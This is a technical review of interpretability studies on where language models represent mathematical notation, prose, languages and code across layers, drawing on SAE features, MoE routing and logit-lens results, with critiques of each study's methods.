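No published count of notation features by layer seems to exist for any of these models. The closest is a count of features tied to particular tokens, by Liu and Deng. For entry *i* and token *t*, they calculate two scores from the weights alone:

$$s^{\text{in}}_i(t)=e_i\cdot E_t,\qquad s^{\text{out}}_i(t)=\text{norm}(d_i)\cdot U_t$$

Here $e_i$ holds the entry's encoder weights, $E_t$ is the token's embedding, $d_i$ is the entry's direction, norm is the model's final normalisation, and $U_t$ is the vector the model uses to score $t$ as its next output. The first score is high for tokens that activate the entry, and the second is high for tokens the entry makes the model more likely to output. An entry counts as token-related if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest.

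On average, 24% of entries in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B qualified by the output score. In both models, the share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. By the input score, Llama's share was very high at the start and almost zero after the first third of the network. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their embeddings. Llama has separate vectors for input and output tokens, whereas Gemma uses the same vectors for both, so a Gemma feature that activates on a caret also tends to make the model more likely to output one.

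This explains why the layer 3 entry in Llama can have a sensible label and still promote `Leg` and `agini`, so those tokens are not evidence against the label. It also means a search for entries promoting `^` or `\` would probably find more of them in the early and late layers of Gemma and the late layers of Llama, even if every layer had the same number of notation features. Such a search would also miss many context features. The entries at layers 15 and 21 of Llama could be context features, or their labels could be wrong.

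*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups features by the documents in which they are active together. Dividing the features of a layer 12 SAE, about 16,000 in total, into two groups produced one for code and mathematics and one for English, of roughly equal size. With three groups, the English part split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for long scientific papers, which suggests that the code and mathematics group is not simply a group for academic writing. The result doesn't show that half the features respond to notation, because the method assigned every feature to a group, and a feature for the word "theorem" could belong to the code and mathematics group. The result also covers only one layer.

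Newer SAE collections would make a proper count easier. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, provides SAEs for every layer of seven models with 24 to 64 layers. Within each set, all layers have the same dictionary size and the same number of active entries per token, either 50 or 100, and almost no entries are permanently inactive. These properties remove several reasons counts from different layers can be misleading, though the reconstruction error can still vary. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a similar release for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters.

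The team behind *Qwen-Scope* uses its SAEs for steering, toxicity classification, further training and the comparison of benchmarks, not for counting notation features. But its method for benchmarks could be adapted. For a collection of texts *D*, it records every entry that is active on at least one text:

$$F(D)=\bigcup_{x\in D}\{\,j: z_j(x)>0\,\}$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the activation of entry *j* at the last token of text *x*. Someone could compute this set for formulas and for prose at every layer, and count the entries that appear only in the first. They would have to include all the tokens of each formula, because the last one is often just a bracket or a dollar sign.

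### Seventy texts in GPT-2 Small

The most detailed comparison of layers so far is A Black Box Made Less Opaque, a series of three LessWrong posts from 2026. Its author presents it as a way of learning the methods and doesn't claim new findings. For the first post, the author ran 70 short texts, written with a language model's help, through GPT-2 Small with SAEs at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. There were ten texts in each of seven categories, and those on mathematics include `E = mc^2` and `lim(x→0) sin(x)/x = 1`.

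The author looks for "specialists", features that reach an activation of 5.0 on many texts in one category and on few others, and ranks them by the count score (texts inside minus texts outside), which can be at most 10 here. These are the best scores among the leading features of each category:

| Category | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
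| Python | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Social media | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Web addresses and HTML | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Languages other than English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conversational English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mathematics score peaks at layer 8 of GPT-2, a relative depth of 0.73, and then declines, unlike the scores for every other category. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 recognises formulas best at that depth, because each text counts for only one point. Scores of 9 and 8 are practically the same, and even the fall to 6 could come from two or three formulas.

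A feature can also get a high score by detecting a single symbol, which doesn't require much understanding of mathematics. Five of the ten formulas contain a caret, and none of the other 60 texts do, so a perfect caret detector would score 5. At layer 6, where the best score was 6, the most active feature for mathematics is labelled "caret symbols or related special characters". All ten formulas contain an equals sign with a space on each side, and so does one line of Python. A detector for that sign would score 10 − 1 = 9 if it activated strongly enough to pass the threshold.

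The emoji in the social media texts work the same way. By contrast, the ten texts in other languages are each in a different language, several with their own scripts, and no single feature covers them all. The high-scoring categories are mostly those whose texts share unusual characters.

The most active feature in each category had a different number at every layer, but this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the layers materially change how the model represents the text. Each layer has its own SAE, which numbers its features independently, so a caret feature that passed unchanged through the whole network would still have four different numbers. Finding out whether the feature had changed would require matching features between the SAEs.

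The fixed threshold of 5.0 also favours later layers, where activations are generally larger. For mathematics, the highest activation was 8.6 at layer 6, 11.8 at layer 8, 22.3 at layer 10 and 19.4 at layer 11. The threshold was therefore 58% of the highest activation at layer 6, but only 22% at layer 10. For formal English, the highest activation rose from 6.6 at layer 6, where even the strongest feature barely passed, to 25.9 at a later layer. The slightly better score for formal English at layer 11 may reflect larger activations more than better recognition.

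### The same content in symbols and words

The dataset for the second post contains 241 sets of matched texts, 688 texts in total. Most sets have three versions, such as `8-3`, "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The more complex formulas include `d/dx(x²) = 2x`, written in words as "The derivative of x squared equals two x" and "The derivative with respect to x of x squared is two times x". The Python sets have only two versions, code and a description in words.

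The author first checked whether the specialist features from the first post also responded to the new texts. Most hardly did, and the author concludes that they had depended on the particular wording of the original 70 texts. The main exceptions were features for texts with distinctive symbols, namely emoji and complex formulas. This makes the symbol features more credible than the rest. It also means that the first post's scores are probably too high for most categories, because the author chose and scored the features on the same texts.

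For simple arithmetic, the best new specialist features scored 33 for symbols, 31 for the first wording and 29 for the second. Entry 7029 scored highest for symbols and entry 4163 for both wordings, and symbols and words shared few of the other top features. GPT-2 therefore seems to have mostly different features for `8-3` and "Eight minus three", though they are about equally selective.

The author takes this as the clearest evidence that specialists detect form rather than meaning. It is evidence against a single feature for the meaning of arithmetic that dominates in all three versions. But "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" share the words "three" and "eight", so entry 4163 could be a feature for number words. `8-3` also has the same form as a football score. The comparison set contains emoji, code and foreign languages, but apparently no scores, dates or phone numbers, which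 would show whether entry 7029 responds to arithmetic or just to digits with a symbol between them.

To measure the overlap more generally, the author took the five best specialists for each version and calculated the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of five that share one feature have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share two have 2/8, or 0.25. At layer 11, the average over all topics was 0.13.

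This overlap is low, but two random lists of five from 24,576 entries would almost never share one. Because each list stops at five, a feature ranked fifth for one version and sixth for another counts as not shared. The average also includes pairs such as French and German greetings, so it doesn't measure mathematics alone.

The second post also reports that specialists appear in earlier layers when a text contains more symbols. This is the series' most direct evidence about depth, but text length could explain it. If the author averaged activations over tokens, as in the first post, a feature with an activation of 15 on the caret of `3^2` and 0 on the two digits would average 5 and pass the threshold. A feature with an activation of 15 on one word of "Three to the power of two" would average only 2.5 over the six words. If activations doubled by layer 11, it would also reach 5 and would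 seem to appear later than the first feature, although the two were equally selective from the start.

Judging by the published examples, the matched texts contain no LaTeX and instead use plain characters such as `3^2` and Unicode symbols such as ∫ and ². The entries on Neuronpedia mostly concern backslashes, dollar signs and braces. The series and the catalogue therefore provide evidence about different kinds of notation, even where they use the same SAEs.

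### The comparison with Gemma 2 9B

The third post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, runs the same 688 texts through Gemma 2 9B at layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of 42. It also repeats the GPT-2 measurements, with slightly different results for the overlap.

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard similarity of specialists | 0.151 | 0.181 |
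| Pairs of versions with no shared specialist | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Average Cohen's *d* of specialists | 5.11 | 7.22 |
| Overlap among the 20 most active features | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| Cosine similarity within a topic, in the summary table | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine similarity between topics, in the summary table | 0.137 | 0.695 |
| Cosine similarity within a topic, in the text | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Cosine similarity between topics, in the text | 0.14 | 0.80 |

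The specialists behave similarly in both models, with about a third of the pairs sharing none of their top five. Gemma's specialists separate their texts more sharply on average, mainly because of a few categories. Both values of *d* are probably inflated because the author selected and scored the features on the same texts.

The cosine similarities compare the activations of all SAE entries, not just the specialists. In both models, different versions of the same topic are more alike than texts on different topics. The author concludes that the model has a few strong features that detect form and a broad pattern of weaker ones that represents meaning. The top five features account for only 3–10% of the total activation in the first post, so most of the activation could belong to such a pattern.

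The summary table and the text of the third post give different values for these similarities, and the author doesn't explain why. The difference is small for GPT-2, where the table matches the second post, and about 0.1 for Gemma. The gap between topics is 0.13 either way, so the main result doesn't depend on which version is correct, but the similarities themselves are uncertain.

A bigger problem is what "meaning" stands for here. The author compared groups of texts, such as simple arithmetic in symbols and simple arithmetic in words. This can show that arithmetic looks like arithmetic. It doesn't test whether `8-3` is closer to "Eight minus three" than to "Five times three", which is what the matched sets would have allowed and what a meaning feature requires. Texts on the same topic also share vocabulary. The second post itself describes topic as a coarse stand-in for meaning. (Other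 experiments address more directly whether formulas and their wordings share a representation.)

Gemma's high similarities may also come from how they were measured. According to the author, each text activates 7–38% of Gemma's dictionary but only about 1% of GPT-2's, so Gemma's representation is denser. Gemma's percentages are surprisingly high, since a standard dictionary for this model on Neuronpedia has about 16,000 entries. Even if each of ten tokens activated 141 different entries, the highest average among the early Gemma dictionaries discussed above, the text would activate only about 9% of the dictionary.

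One possible explanation is the first token. When the Qwen team trained its SAEs, it had to filter out activation vectors of extreme length, which in two of its models came especially from the first token of each text. The author of the series doesn't mention excluding that token. If Gemma's first token activates thousands of entries regardless of what follows, it makes all texts look alike. Suppose two texts have perpendicular vectors of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0. If both also contain the same extra vector of length 1.5, perpendicular to the other two, their similarity becomes

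$$\frac{1.5^2}{1^2+1.5^2}=\frac{2.25}{3.25}\approx 0.69$$

which is about the value in the table for unrelated topics. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by repeating the analysis without the first token.

Two other measures in the third post are weaker evidence than the author suggests. The first is a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the texts vary most. The top two directions account for 12.8% of the variation in GPT-2 and 52.5% in Gemma, and the author treats this as the share explained by topic. But these directions can also reflect text length or any other difference between the texts. The second measure is the number of features each version activates. The two models ranked the versions very similarly (a correlation of 0.87), which the author counts as evidence that form determines the pattern. But longer texts activate more features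 in any model, so this ranking may mostly reflect length.

### What the series can say about depth

The shallowest layers tested in the series are layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, at relative depths of 0.55 and 0.56. In the first post, all seven categories already had a specialist at layer 6, which shows only that the specialists form at layer 6 or earlier. The backslash entry at GPT-2's embeddings suggests that specialists for single symbols could form much earlier, but no experiment in the series could have detected that.

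The same limit applies to the claim that topics form clusters earlier in GPT-2 than in Gemma. Clusters appeared at all four layers examined in GPT-2, but only at the last layer in Gemma. "Early" here means halfway through the network. Gemma may also have clusters before the last layer, since a component common to all texts could hide them at layers 23, 30 and 37 and then weaken by layer 41.

Differences between the later layers can still be informative. If a symbol feature were much more selective at layer 8 than at layer 11, this would suggest that GPT-2 represents the symbol less clearly as it prepares its output. The mathematics scores in the first post fit that idea, but they come from only ten formulas and use a threshold that favours later layers. A fairer test would use each feature's own typical activation as the threshold and score the feature on new formulas.

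### Do the features affect the answers?

For the third post, the author also used a language model to generate 88 mathematical problems in three forms each, 264 in total. They ranged from `2 + 2 =` to logarithms and remainders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The author then checked whether a specialist was more active on the problems that the model solved.

According to the summary table, activation was significantly correlated with correct answers in 9 of 12 combinations of form and layer in Gemma, including all three at the last layer. In GPT-2, the count was 2 of 12, which is unsurprising because the model solved almost nothing. For Python, foreign languages and formal English, the counts were 0 of 32 in Gemma and 1 of 32 in GPT-2, about what chance would produce.

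The text of the post, however, reports a link between activation and success only at intermediate layers and minimal correlation at the last layers, where 2 of 8 combinations are significant and less than 3% of the variation in accuracy is explained. But the table has 4 significant results for mathematics at the last layers of the two models, 3 of them in Gemma. Because of this conflict, the series can't show at which depth activation is most closely related to success.

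Even a consistent correlation with difficulty could arise because harder problems tend to be longer and contain different symbols. A feature for brackets could be more active on `((2 + 3) × 4) - 7 =` than on `2 + 2 =` without contributing to either answer. Comparing problems of the same length and layout would help rule this out.

Ablation, which here meant setting each specialist feature to zero and checking whether the model's most likely next token changed, is more informative. For mathematics, it had an effect in 4 of 12 combinations of form and layer in GPT-2 and 2 of 12 in Gemma. For the other topics, it had an effect in 3 of 32 in GPT-2 and 4 of 32 in Gemma. The largest effects were in foreign languages. Removing one feature changed the next token on about 58% of German prompts at layer 10 of GPT-2, and on about 91% of Spanish prompts at layer 37 of Gemma. The paper concludes that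 GPT-2 is easier to steer than Gemma on mathematics, but 4 and 2 out of 12 are too close to establish a difference.

The controls were ablations of random features and of specialists from other topics. But most random features are inactive on any given text, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Liu and Deng's control is stricter because they remove a feature of similar size that is active at the same position. The Gemma features may also have been removed one layer too early, which could have weakened the effect. The paper describes changing the residual stream before each layer, which is where the GPT-2 SAEs read it. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B read it after the layer, and those for Gemma 2 9B may do the same.

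When ablating a feature changes GPT-2's next token after a formula, the feature probably helps the model continue the notation rather than do arithmetic. In the second post, GPT-2 continued `2+2` with `+2+2+2+2+2` and "two plus two" with "plus two plus two". It kept to the form of the prompt without giving the answer, so there was no correct calculation for an ablation to disrupt.

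## Do features for ordinary prose appear at different depths?

Features for ordinary prose also appear at different depths, in a rough order. Punctuation and word frequency are easiest to read in early layers, while emotional content, sentence structure and the language of a text stand out in later ones. Notation features could be following the same order, in which case their depth would depend on how much context they need and have little to do with mathematics. Most studies measured either prose or notation, so the best available test is to compare similar properties: punctuation with operators, word meaning with mathematical content, and the language of a text with whether text is inside a formula.

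### Punctuation and operators

A comma, like a plus sign, is usually a single token, so the model can identify it from the embedding. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) followed one English sentence through the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. In layers 0–2, the active features responded mostly to commas and to function words such as "has" and "the". In layers 4–8 they responded to phrases, and some in layer 15 stayed active across almost the whole sentence. This is only one example, and the researchers looked only at features they had already classed as specific to English.

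Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, provide broader evidence, though they measured the arrangement of activation vectors and not individual features. They ran English excerpts of up to 100 tokens through three models and saved the vector at the last token in an early, a middle and a late layer. For each excerpt, they found the 1,000 nearest vectors among 15,000 reference excerpts and estimated in how many independent directions these neighbours vary. They then tried to predict this number, the local dimension, from 46 properties of the excerpt. R² is the share of the variation that they could predict:

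| Model and layer | R², all properties | R², without four surface properties | Three strongest predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, 2 | 0.256 | 0.215 | length, proper nouns, punctuation |
| Pythia-6.9B, 16 | 0.505 | 0.476 | common nouns, characters per token, pronouns |
| Pythia-6.9B, 31 | 0.263 | 0.257 | common nouns, proper nouns, verbs as sentence heads |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2 | 0.246 | 0.199 | length, verbs as sentence heads, punctuation |
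| Qwen2.5-7B, 14 | 0.547 | 0.527 | characters per token, pronouns, subjects |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 27 | 0.432 | 0.419 | verbs as sentence heads, common nouns, proper nouns |
| Apertus-8B, 2 | 0.270 | 0.206 | length, verbs as sentence heads, number of sentences |
| Apertus-8B, 16 | 0.439 | 0.416 | common nouns, subjects, characters per token |
| Apertus-8B, 31 | 0.311 | 0.291 | proper nouns, subjects, length |

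The four surface properties are the number of sentences, the number of tokens, the average sentence length and the average number of characters per token. Leaving them out worsens the predictions most at layer 2. Punctuation is among the five strongest predictors at layer 2 in all three models and at none of the later layers, but shuffling its values lowered R² by only 0.01–0.03, compared with 0.16–0.20 for length.

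The researchers cut each excerpt at a full stop, so the last token is nearly always the same character, and its embedding can't explain why excerpts differ. This means that by layer 2, attention or position information has already given the full stop some trace of the text before it. Similarly, after only two or three layers, a token near the end of a formula might reflect how many operators came before it.

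The share of numerals is the leading predictor closest to notation, and it ranks fifth at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B. Excerpts with many common nouns and long tokens tended to have a low local dimension, and Domenichelli and colleagues describe such excerpts as typical of technical writing. Technical writing contains more formulas, so part of the apparent effect of nouns in the middle layers could come from subject matter or symbols.

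### Word meaning and mathematical content

In *Where meaning lives*, the widest comparison of word properties, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied 58 properties that psychologists use to describe words, such as how often a word occurs, how concrete it is, how pleasant it is and how strongly people associate it with a smell. Five of their ten models generate text, and the other five read it in both directions, as BERT does. At every layer, they trained linear probes on 4,000 words at a time to predict each property from the word's vector.

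Word frequency and similar properties peaked early, and experiential, emotional and social ones later. To summarise a property's depth, Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the relative depths of the layers, weighting each by how far its score exceeds that of the worst layer:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}(\ell/L)\,(s_\ell-s_{\min})}{\sum_{\ell}(s_\ell-s_{\min})}$$

where $s_\ell$ is the score at layer ℓ and *L* is the number of layers. When they read words in context, the order of the 58 properties by this measure correlated at more than 0.3 between every pair of models, and at over 0.7 between some models of the same type. Shared ordering across such different models is good evidence that the sequence is real. But the differences between layers are small, because most properties kept 80–90% of their best score through much of the network. Subtracting the worst layer's score makes these small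 differences look larger.

Word frequency may partly be a surface property too. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into several pieces, so a probe could learn to recognize rare words by their vectors, which are averaged over unusual fragments.

The apparent depth also depended on how the researchers presented each word. They tried it alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 ordinary sentences whose vectors they averaged. Words presented alone had lower scores and later, sharper peaks. The GPT-2 Small experiments on mathematics used short formulas with no surrounding text, so the same formulas inside a paragraph might have given an earlier or flatter peak.

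The choice of score also affected which layers ranked best. Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings, which was always negative, so the subtraction raised every layer's score. For example, a layer with a real R² of 0.40 and a shuffled R² of −0.10 scores 0.50, while a layer with 0.38 and −0.15 scores 0.53 and ranks higher, although its probe predicts the ratings less well. In the models that read in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by plain R² but only 7% by the adjusted score. In the text-generating models, the share was below 1% by either score, so their decline near the output doesn't depend on this choice.

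If mathematical content behaves like word meaning, it should be easiest to read from the middle layers and harder to read near the end of the network. It might also need more layers than word meaning, because the model has to assemble an expression such as x² + 1 from several tokens.

When Gemma-3-4B is about to produce a noun, relatively few SAE features respond consistently before layers 15–17. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, used a language model to write ten sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, removed the nouns, and recorded which features were active at the last remaining token. They counted a feature if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero for at least one noun. The count was about 1,500 at layer 17 and 3,500 at layer 24 (relative depths of 0.52 and 0.73), and then stayed level.

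Chlapanis and colleagues interpret the rise as the model starting to choose its next word. The count would also rise if the later SAEs allowed more active features per token, so the exact numbers are uncertain. By contrast, the number of features that responded to at least five nouns of the same category, such as social or emotional nouns, increased slightly after layer 15, stayed level, and jumped in the last layer.

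The same token can thus carry information about both the text so far and the next word, with more about the next word in later layers. Comparing the depth of features for a noun the model predicts with the depth of features for a symbol it reads would mix up these two kinds of information.

### Languages and "inside a formula"

A feature for French text, like one for the inside of a formula, has to stay active over many different tokens. Andrylie and colleagues looked for language features in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages and SAEs with about 131,000 entries per layer. A feature qualified if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in one language, and its rate in every other language was less than half as high. Only 540 of about two million entries qualified, and most were in the middle to late layers. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2.

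The test excludes most features for rare symbols. A feature for the letter "ß" would fail, because far fewer than 10% of German tokens contain it. The result is therefore comparable to findings about context features for formulas, but is little evidence about symbol features. It is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that neurons for French and for Go code are mostly in the middle layers of Pythia.

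These SAEs read the output of each feed-forward block, not the residual stream, so a language feature in layer 12 represents something that layer's block adds. The residual stream may have contained the same information since layer 0, particularly for a language with its own alphabet. Near the output, the model also has to produce words in the right language, so some of the later features probably have more to do with choosing words than with recognising the language. Andrylie and colleagues checked which output tokens each feature promotes and found that deeper features increasingly promoted tokens from their own language.

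Features active in 9 to 15 languages had the opposite distribution, with most in the early to middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues think this supports the view that early layers convert different languages into a common representation of meaning, which later layers turn back into a particular language. That may be right, but some of the shared features could just be features for commas, full stops or digits, which also occur in almost all of these languages.

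The researchers also strengthened the features for one language at a time while the model generated text. When the model wrote Python, it often switched the comments and quoted text to that language but kept the code itself in English. With the German features strengthened, for example, it put a German sentence inside a `print` command. The model evidently still distinguished code from ordinary text. The experiment changed every layer at once, so it doesn't show at which layers the model makes this distinction.

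### What routers separate at each layer

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to compare kinds of text, because a router in each layer sends every token to a few experts. If formulas and prose go to different experts at layer 3, the model must already distinguish at least some of their tokens. It may also distinguish them when they go to the same experts, since the router doesn't have to use everything in the residual stream.

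*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found little systematic variation in routing between sources such as scientific papers and code in 2024, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 10 million tokens with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at layers 4, 12 and 20 of 24. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection, so a value of 1 means no preference. Most values were close to 1 at all three depths, but a few were high for scientific papers and for code.

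This method could easily underestimate how specialized an expert is in formulas, because scientific papers are mostly prose. Suppose papers make up 10% of all tokens, and a fifth of those tokens are in formulas. An expert in gpt-oss-20b receives 12.5% of tokens on average. If an expert received every formula token and the rest of its tokens came evenly from all other text, papers would account for about 23% of its tokens. Its value would then be only 2.3, despite it processing every formula.

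Lasy and colleagues also tested how well the current token alone predicts the choice of expert. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the token scored 0.30 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, while SAE features scored 0.73. At layer 11 of a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the scores were 0.56 and 0.74. So by the middle of gpt-oss-20b, knowing that a token is a caret probably helps fairly little in predicting where the router will send it.

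*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares mathematics, code, English and four other languages at every layer of a mixture-of-experts model. For each kind of text *d*, it measures how far the distribution over experts differs from the average of all seven:

$$D(d)=\sum_e p(e\mid d)\,\ln\frac{p(e\mid d)}{\bar p(e)}$$

where $p(e\mid d)$ is the share of *d*'s routing that goes to expert *e*, and $\bar p(e)$ is the average share. Overall, routing differed more between the kinds of text in deeper layers, and most in the last ones. Code departed from the average in the early layers. Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese stayed close to it until the final layers, where they separated sharply.

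The measure favours code somewhat, because the four languages make up four sevenths of the average. If code alone used one expert and the other six kinds of text used another, *D* would be ln 7, or 1.95, for code. If the four languages shared one expert and the remaining three kinds of text used another, *D* would be ln(7/4), or 0.56, for the languages. The language texts are also versions of the same exam that supplies some of the English texts, whereas the code differs in both form and content.

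The written results don't describe mathematics separately, and the mathematics texts would be hard to interpret anyway because they combine GSM8K, whose word problems are mostly ordinary English, with MATH, which uses a lot of LaTeX. The code texts included complete solutions so that the routing would reflect actual code.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B that promotes the braces that close LaTeX expressions. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and measured how much the expert differed from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The tokens it received scored 0.07, and the tokens it promoted scored 0.35. The expert therefore receives a fairly ordinary mixture of tokens but has an unusual effect on the output.

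Across the whole model, what experts promote also became much more specialised towards the last layers. Part of this increase may come from the measurement, which interprets each expert's output as if it came from the final layer. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that this works poorly in early layers. Their label for the LaTeX expert may also be too narrow, because they based it on the 20 texts where the expert had its strongest effect. Lasy and colleagues found that, in the same model, the 20 SAE features that best predicted when an expert was selected fell into almost 11 topic clusters on average.

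A layer could process two kinds of text differently even if it routed them identically. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the most important neurons still differ between domains when the size of the routing weights is ignored. Within a single expert, some neurons could process formulas and others prose.

### Formal syntax or distinctive marks?

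If models do recognise notation in early layers, one explanation is that notation is formal, with strict rules and a small set of symbols. Another is that it contains characters that rarely occur elsewhere. LaTeX has both properties, so comparing it with English can't distinguish between these explanations.

Distinctive marks make recognition easier. Suppose `\frac` is 200 times as common in formulas as in prose, and a digit three times as common. If tokens were independent evidence, one `\frac` would be almost as strong evidence of a formula as five digits, since 3⁵ = 243. The model can recognize `\frac` from one embedding, but it needs attention to combine five digits.

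Emoji are distinctive marks with no formal syntax, while much of Python consists of ordinary words in formal syntax. Emoji features generally scored higher in GPT-2 Small, which favours the explanation based on marks, although that experiment did not cover the first half of the network.

The routing results for languages suggest otherwise. Korean, Japanese and Chinese have scripts that a model can recognise from almost any token, yet they separated later than code. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet with added accents, so if marks alone determined the depth, it should have separated later than the other three. The description of the results mentions no such difference.

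These findings are compatible if the model recognises a kind of text at one depth and starts treating it differently at another. The model could identify Korean script at the embeddings but may not need separate experts for it until it has to produce Korean words. In between, it could process a Korean exam question much like an English one. Code may need different treatment from the start, since indentation and brackets matter in ways that they don't in prose. On this view, distinctive marks determine how early a formula can be recognised, and its syntax affects how early the model starts processing it differently. The evidence for the effect of syntax comes from code in one model, and nobody has shown that it holds for LaTeX.

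The 15 languages studied by Andrylie and colleagues would allow a better test of the marks. Thai, Hindi and Korean each have a script that no other language in the set uses, while Spanish and Portuguese share nearly all their letters. A probe on the residual stream should recognise Thai at layer 0 but tell Spanish from Portuguese only after several layers. The published count by layer can't test this prediction, because it combines all the languages and covers only what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream.

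To test the effect of formal syntax, the most useful comparison would be a formal language with hardly any special symbols. COBOL, an old business programming language, is a good candidate because programmers can write `add 2 to x giving y`. If models separate COBOL from English as early as they separate LaTeX from English, formal syntax must matter by itself. If they separate COBOL much later, LaTeX features probably appear early because of the backslashes and carets.

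## At which layers do a formula and its wording in English share a representation?

A model can recognise `5+3` as notation without representing it in the same way as "five plus three". In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, "2 + 2" and "two plus two" had mostly different top features but similar overall activations, though the comparison covered only the second half of each network. Experiments on all layers of Llama models found that a sum resembles its own wording more than other wordings mainly in the early to middle layers, and that this extra similarity is almost gone by the end of the network. The sums were very short, so evidence on longer expressions has to come from related cases, such as theorems written in two proof languages.

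### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its early layers, computes there in the middle layers, and converts the result into the required form in the last layers. Alternatively, a model could keep a separate part of its vectors for each kind of input. The hypothesis is named after a theory that one region of the human brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and other senses.

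A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little by itself, because even unrelated texts can have similar vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity of texts that don't match. For formulas and their wordings, the excess similarity at layer ℓ is

$$\Delta_\ell=\overline{\cos}\big(h_\ell(\text{formula}),\,h_\ell(\text{its wording})\big)-\overline{\cos}\big(h_\ell(\text{formula}),\,h_\ell(\text{another wording})\big)$$

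where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream and the bars are averages over pairs. If `5+3` has a similarity of 0.8 with "five plus three" and 0.7 with other wordings on average, the excess is 0.1.

They tested this on 1,123 additions and multiplications, comparing every expression with every wording. The second number had one digit, and the first number and the result had at most two. The excess was high in the early to middle layers and then fell gradually to almost zero. For Chinese sentences and their English translations, it was largest in the middle layers.

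The earlier rise for arithmetic may have little to do with the meaning of the sums. In the translation experiment, the researchers read the vector at the last token and ended every English text with the words "This represents", so the last token could not identify the sentence. They don't mention a similar ending for the sums. If they also read the sums at the last token, they compared `3` with "three", whose embeddings are already close, and this alone could produce a high excess in the first layers.

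A better test compares expressions with the same value but different numbers. `5+3` was more similar to "two plus six" than to wordings with another value. This is more interesting than a match between `3` and "three", but the size of the numbers could explain it. If two additions have the same result and their second numbers lie between 1 and 9, their first numbers differ by at most 8. A model could therefore represent `52+7` and "fifty-four plus five" similarly without adding anything. The reported counts also add up only if the same-value group includes the exact translations, which would make up about 8% of the group and raise its average similarity.

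Wu and colleagues used a stronger control for a different kind of formula. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that state who did what to whom, such as `sell.agent(x1, Eleanor)`. For 2,233 sentences with two names, they made a false version of the formula by swapping the names, which left the set of symbols unchanged. The sentence was more similar to the correct formula than to the false one. The result held after they shuffled the parts of the formula, although BLOOM, the oldest model in the test, did little better than chance. A similar control for arithmetic would need subtraction or division, because swapping the numbers in `5+3` doesn't change its value.

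### Reading intermediate vectors as words

Wu and colleagues also propose that the shared space is organised around the language that dominates the training data, which is usually English. They tested this with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer. A model normally turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens does the same at layer ℓ:

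$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(O\,h_\ell)$$

Here *O* contains one output vector per token. If $h_\ell$ points most strongly towards the output vector for "three", the lens shows "three" as the most likely next token at that layer.

For arithmetic, the researchers gave the model unfinished equations such as `8=5+` and compared the probabilities of `3` and "three". The two were about equally likely until around layer 25 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.8, after which the digit was more likely. When Llama-3 predicted the next word of a Chinese text, the English translation was clearly more likely than the Chinese word from layer 17 to layer 31. The arithmetic result is therefore weaker evidence that the model works in English. The lens would also show a tie in early layers if it couldn't decode either answer.

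English does not seem to have a special role. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the intermediate layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, which has no dominant language, the lens mostly showed symbols with no clear meaning, yet the representations of translations were still more similar than those of unrelated sentences. Models can therefore share representations between languages without using one of them as the common form, and the same may be true of formulas and prose.

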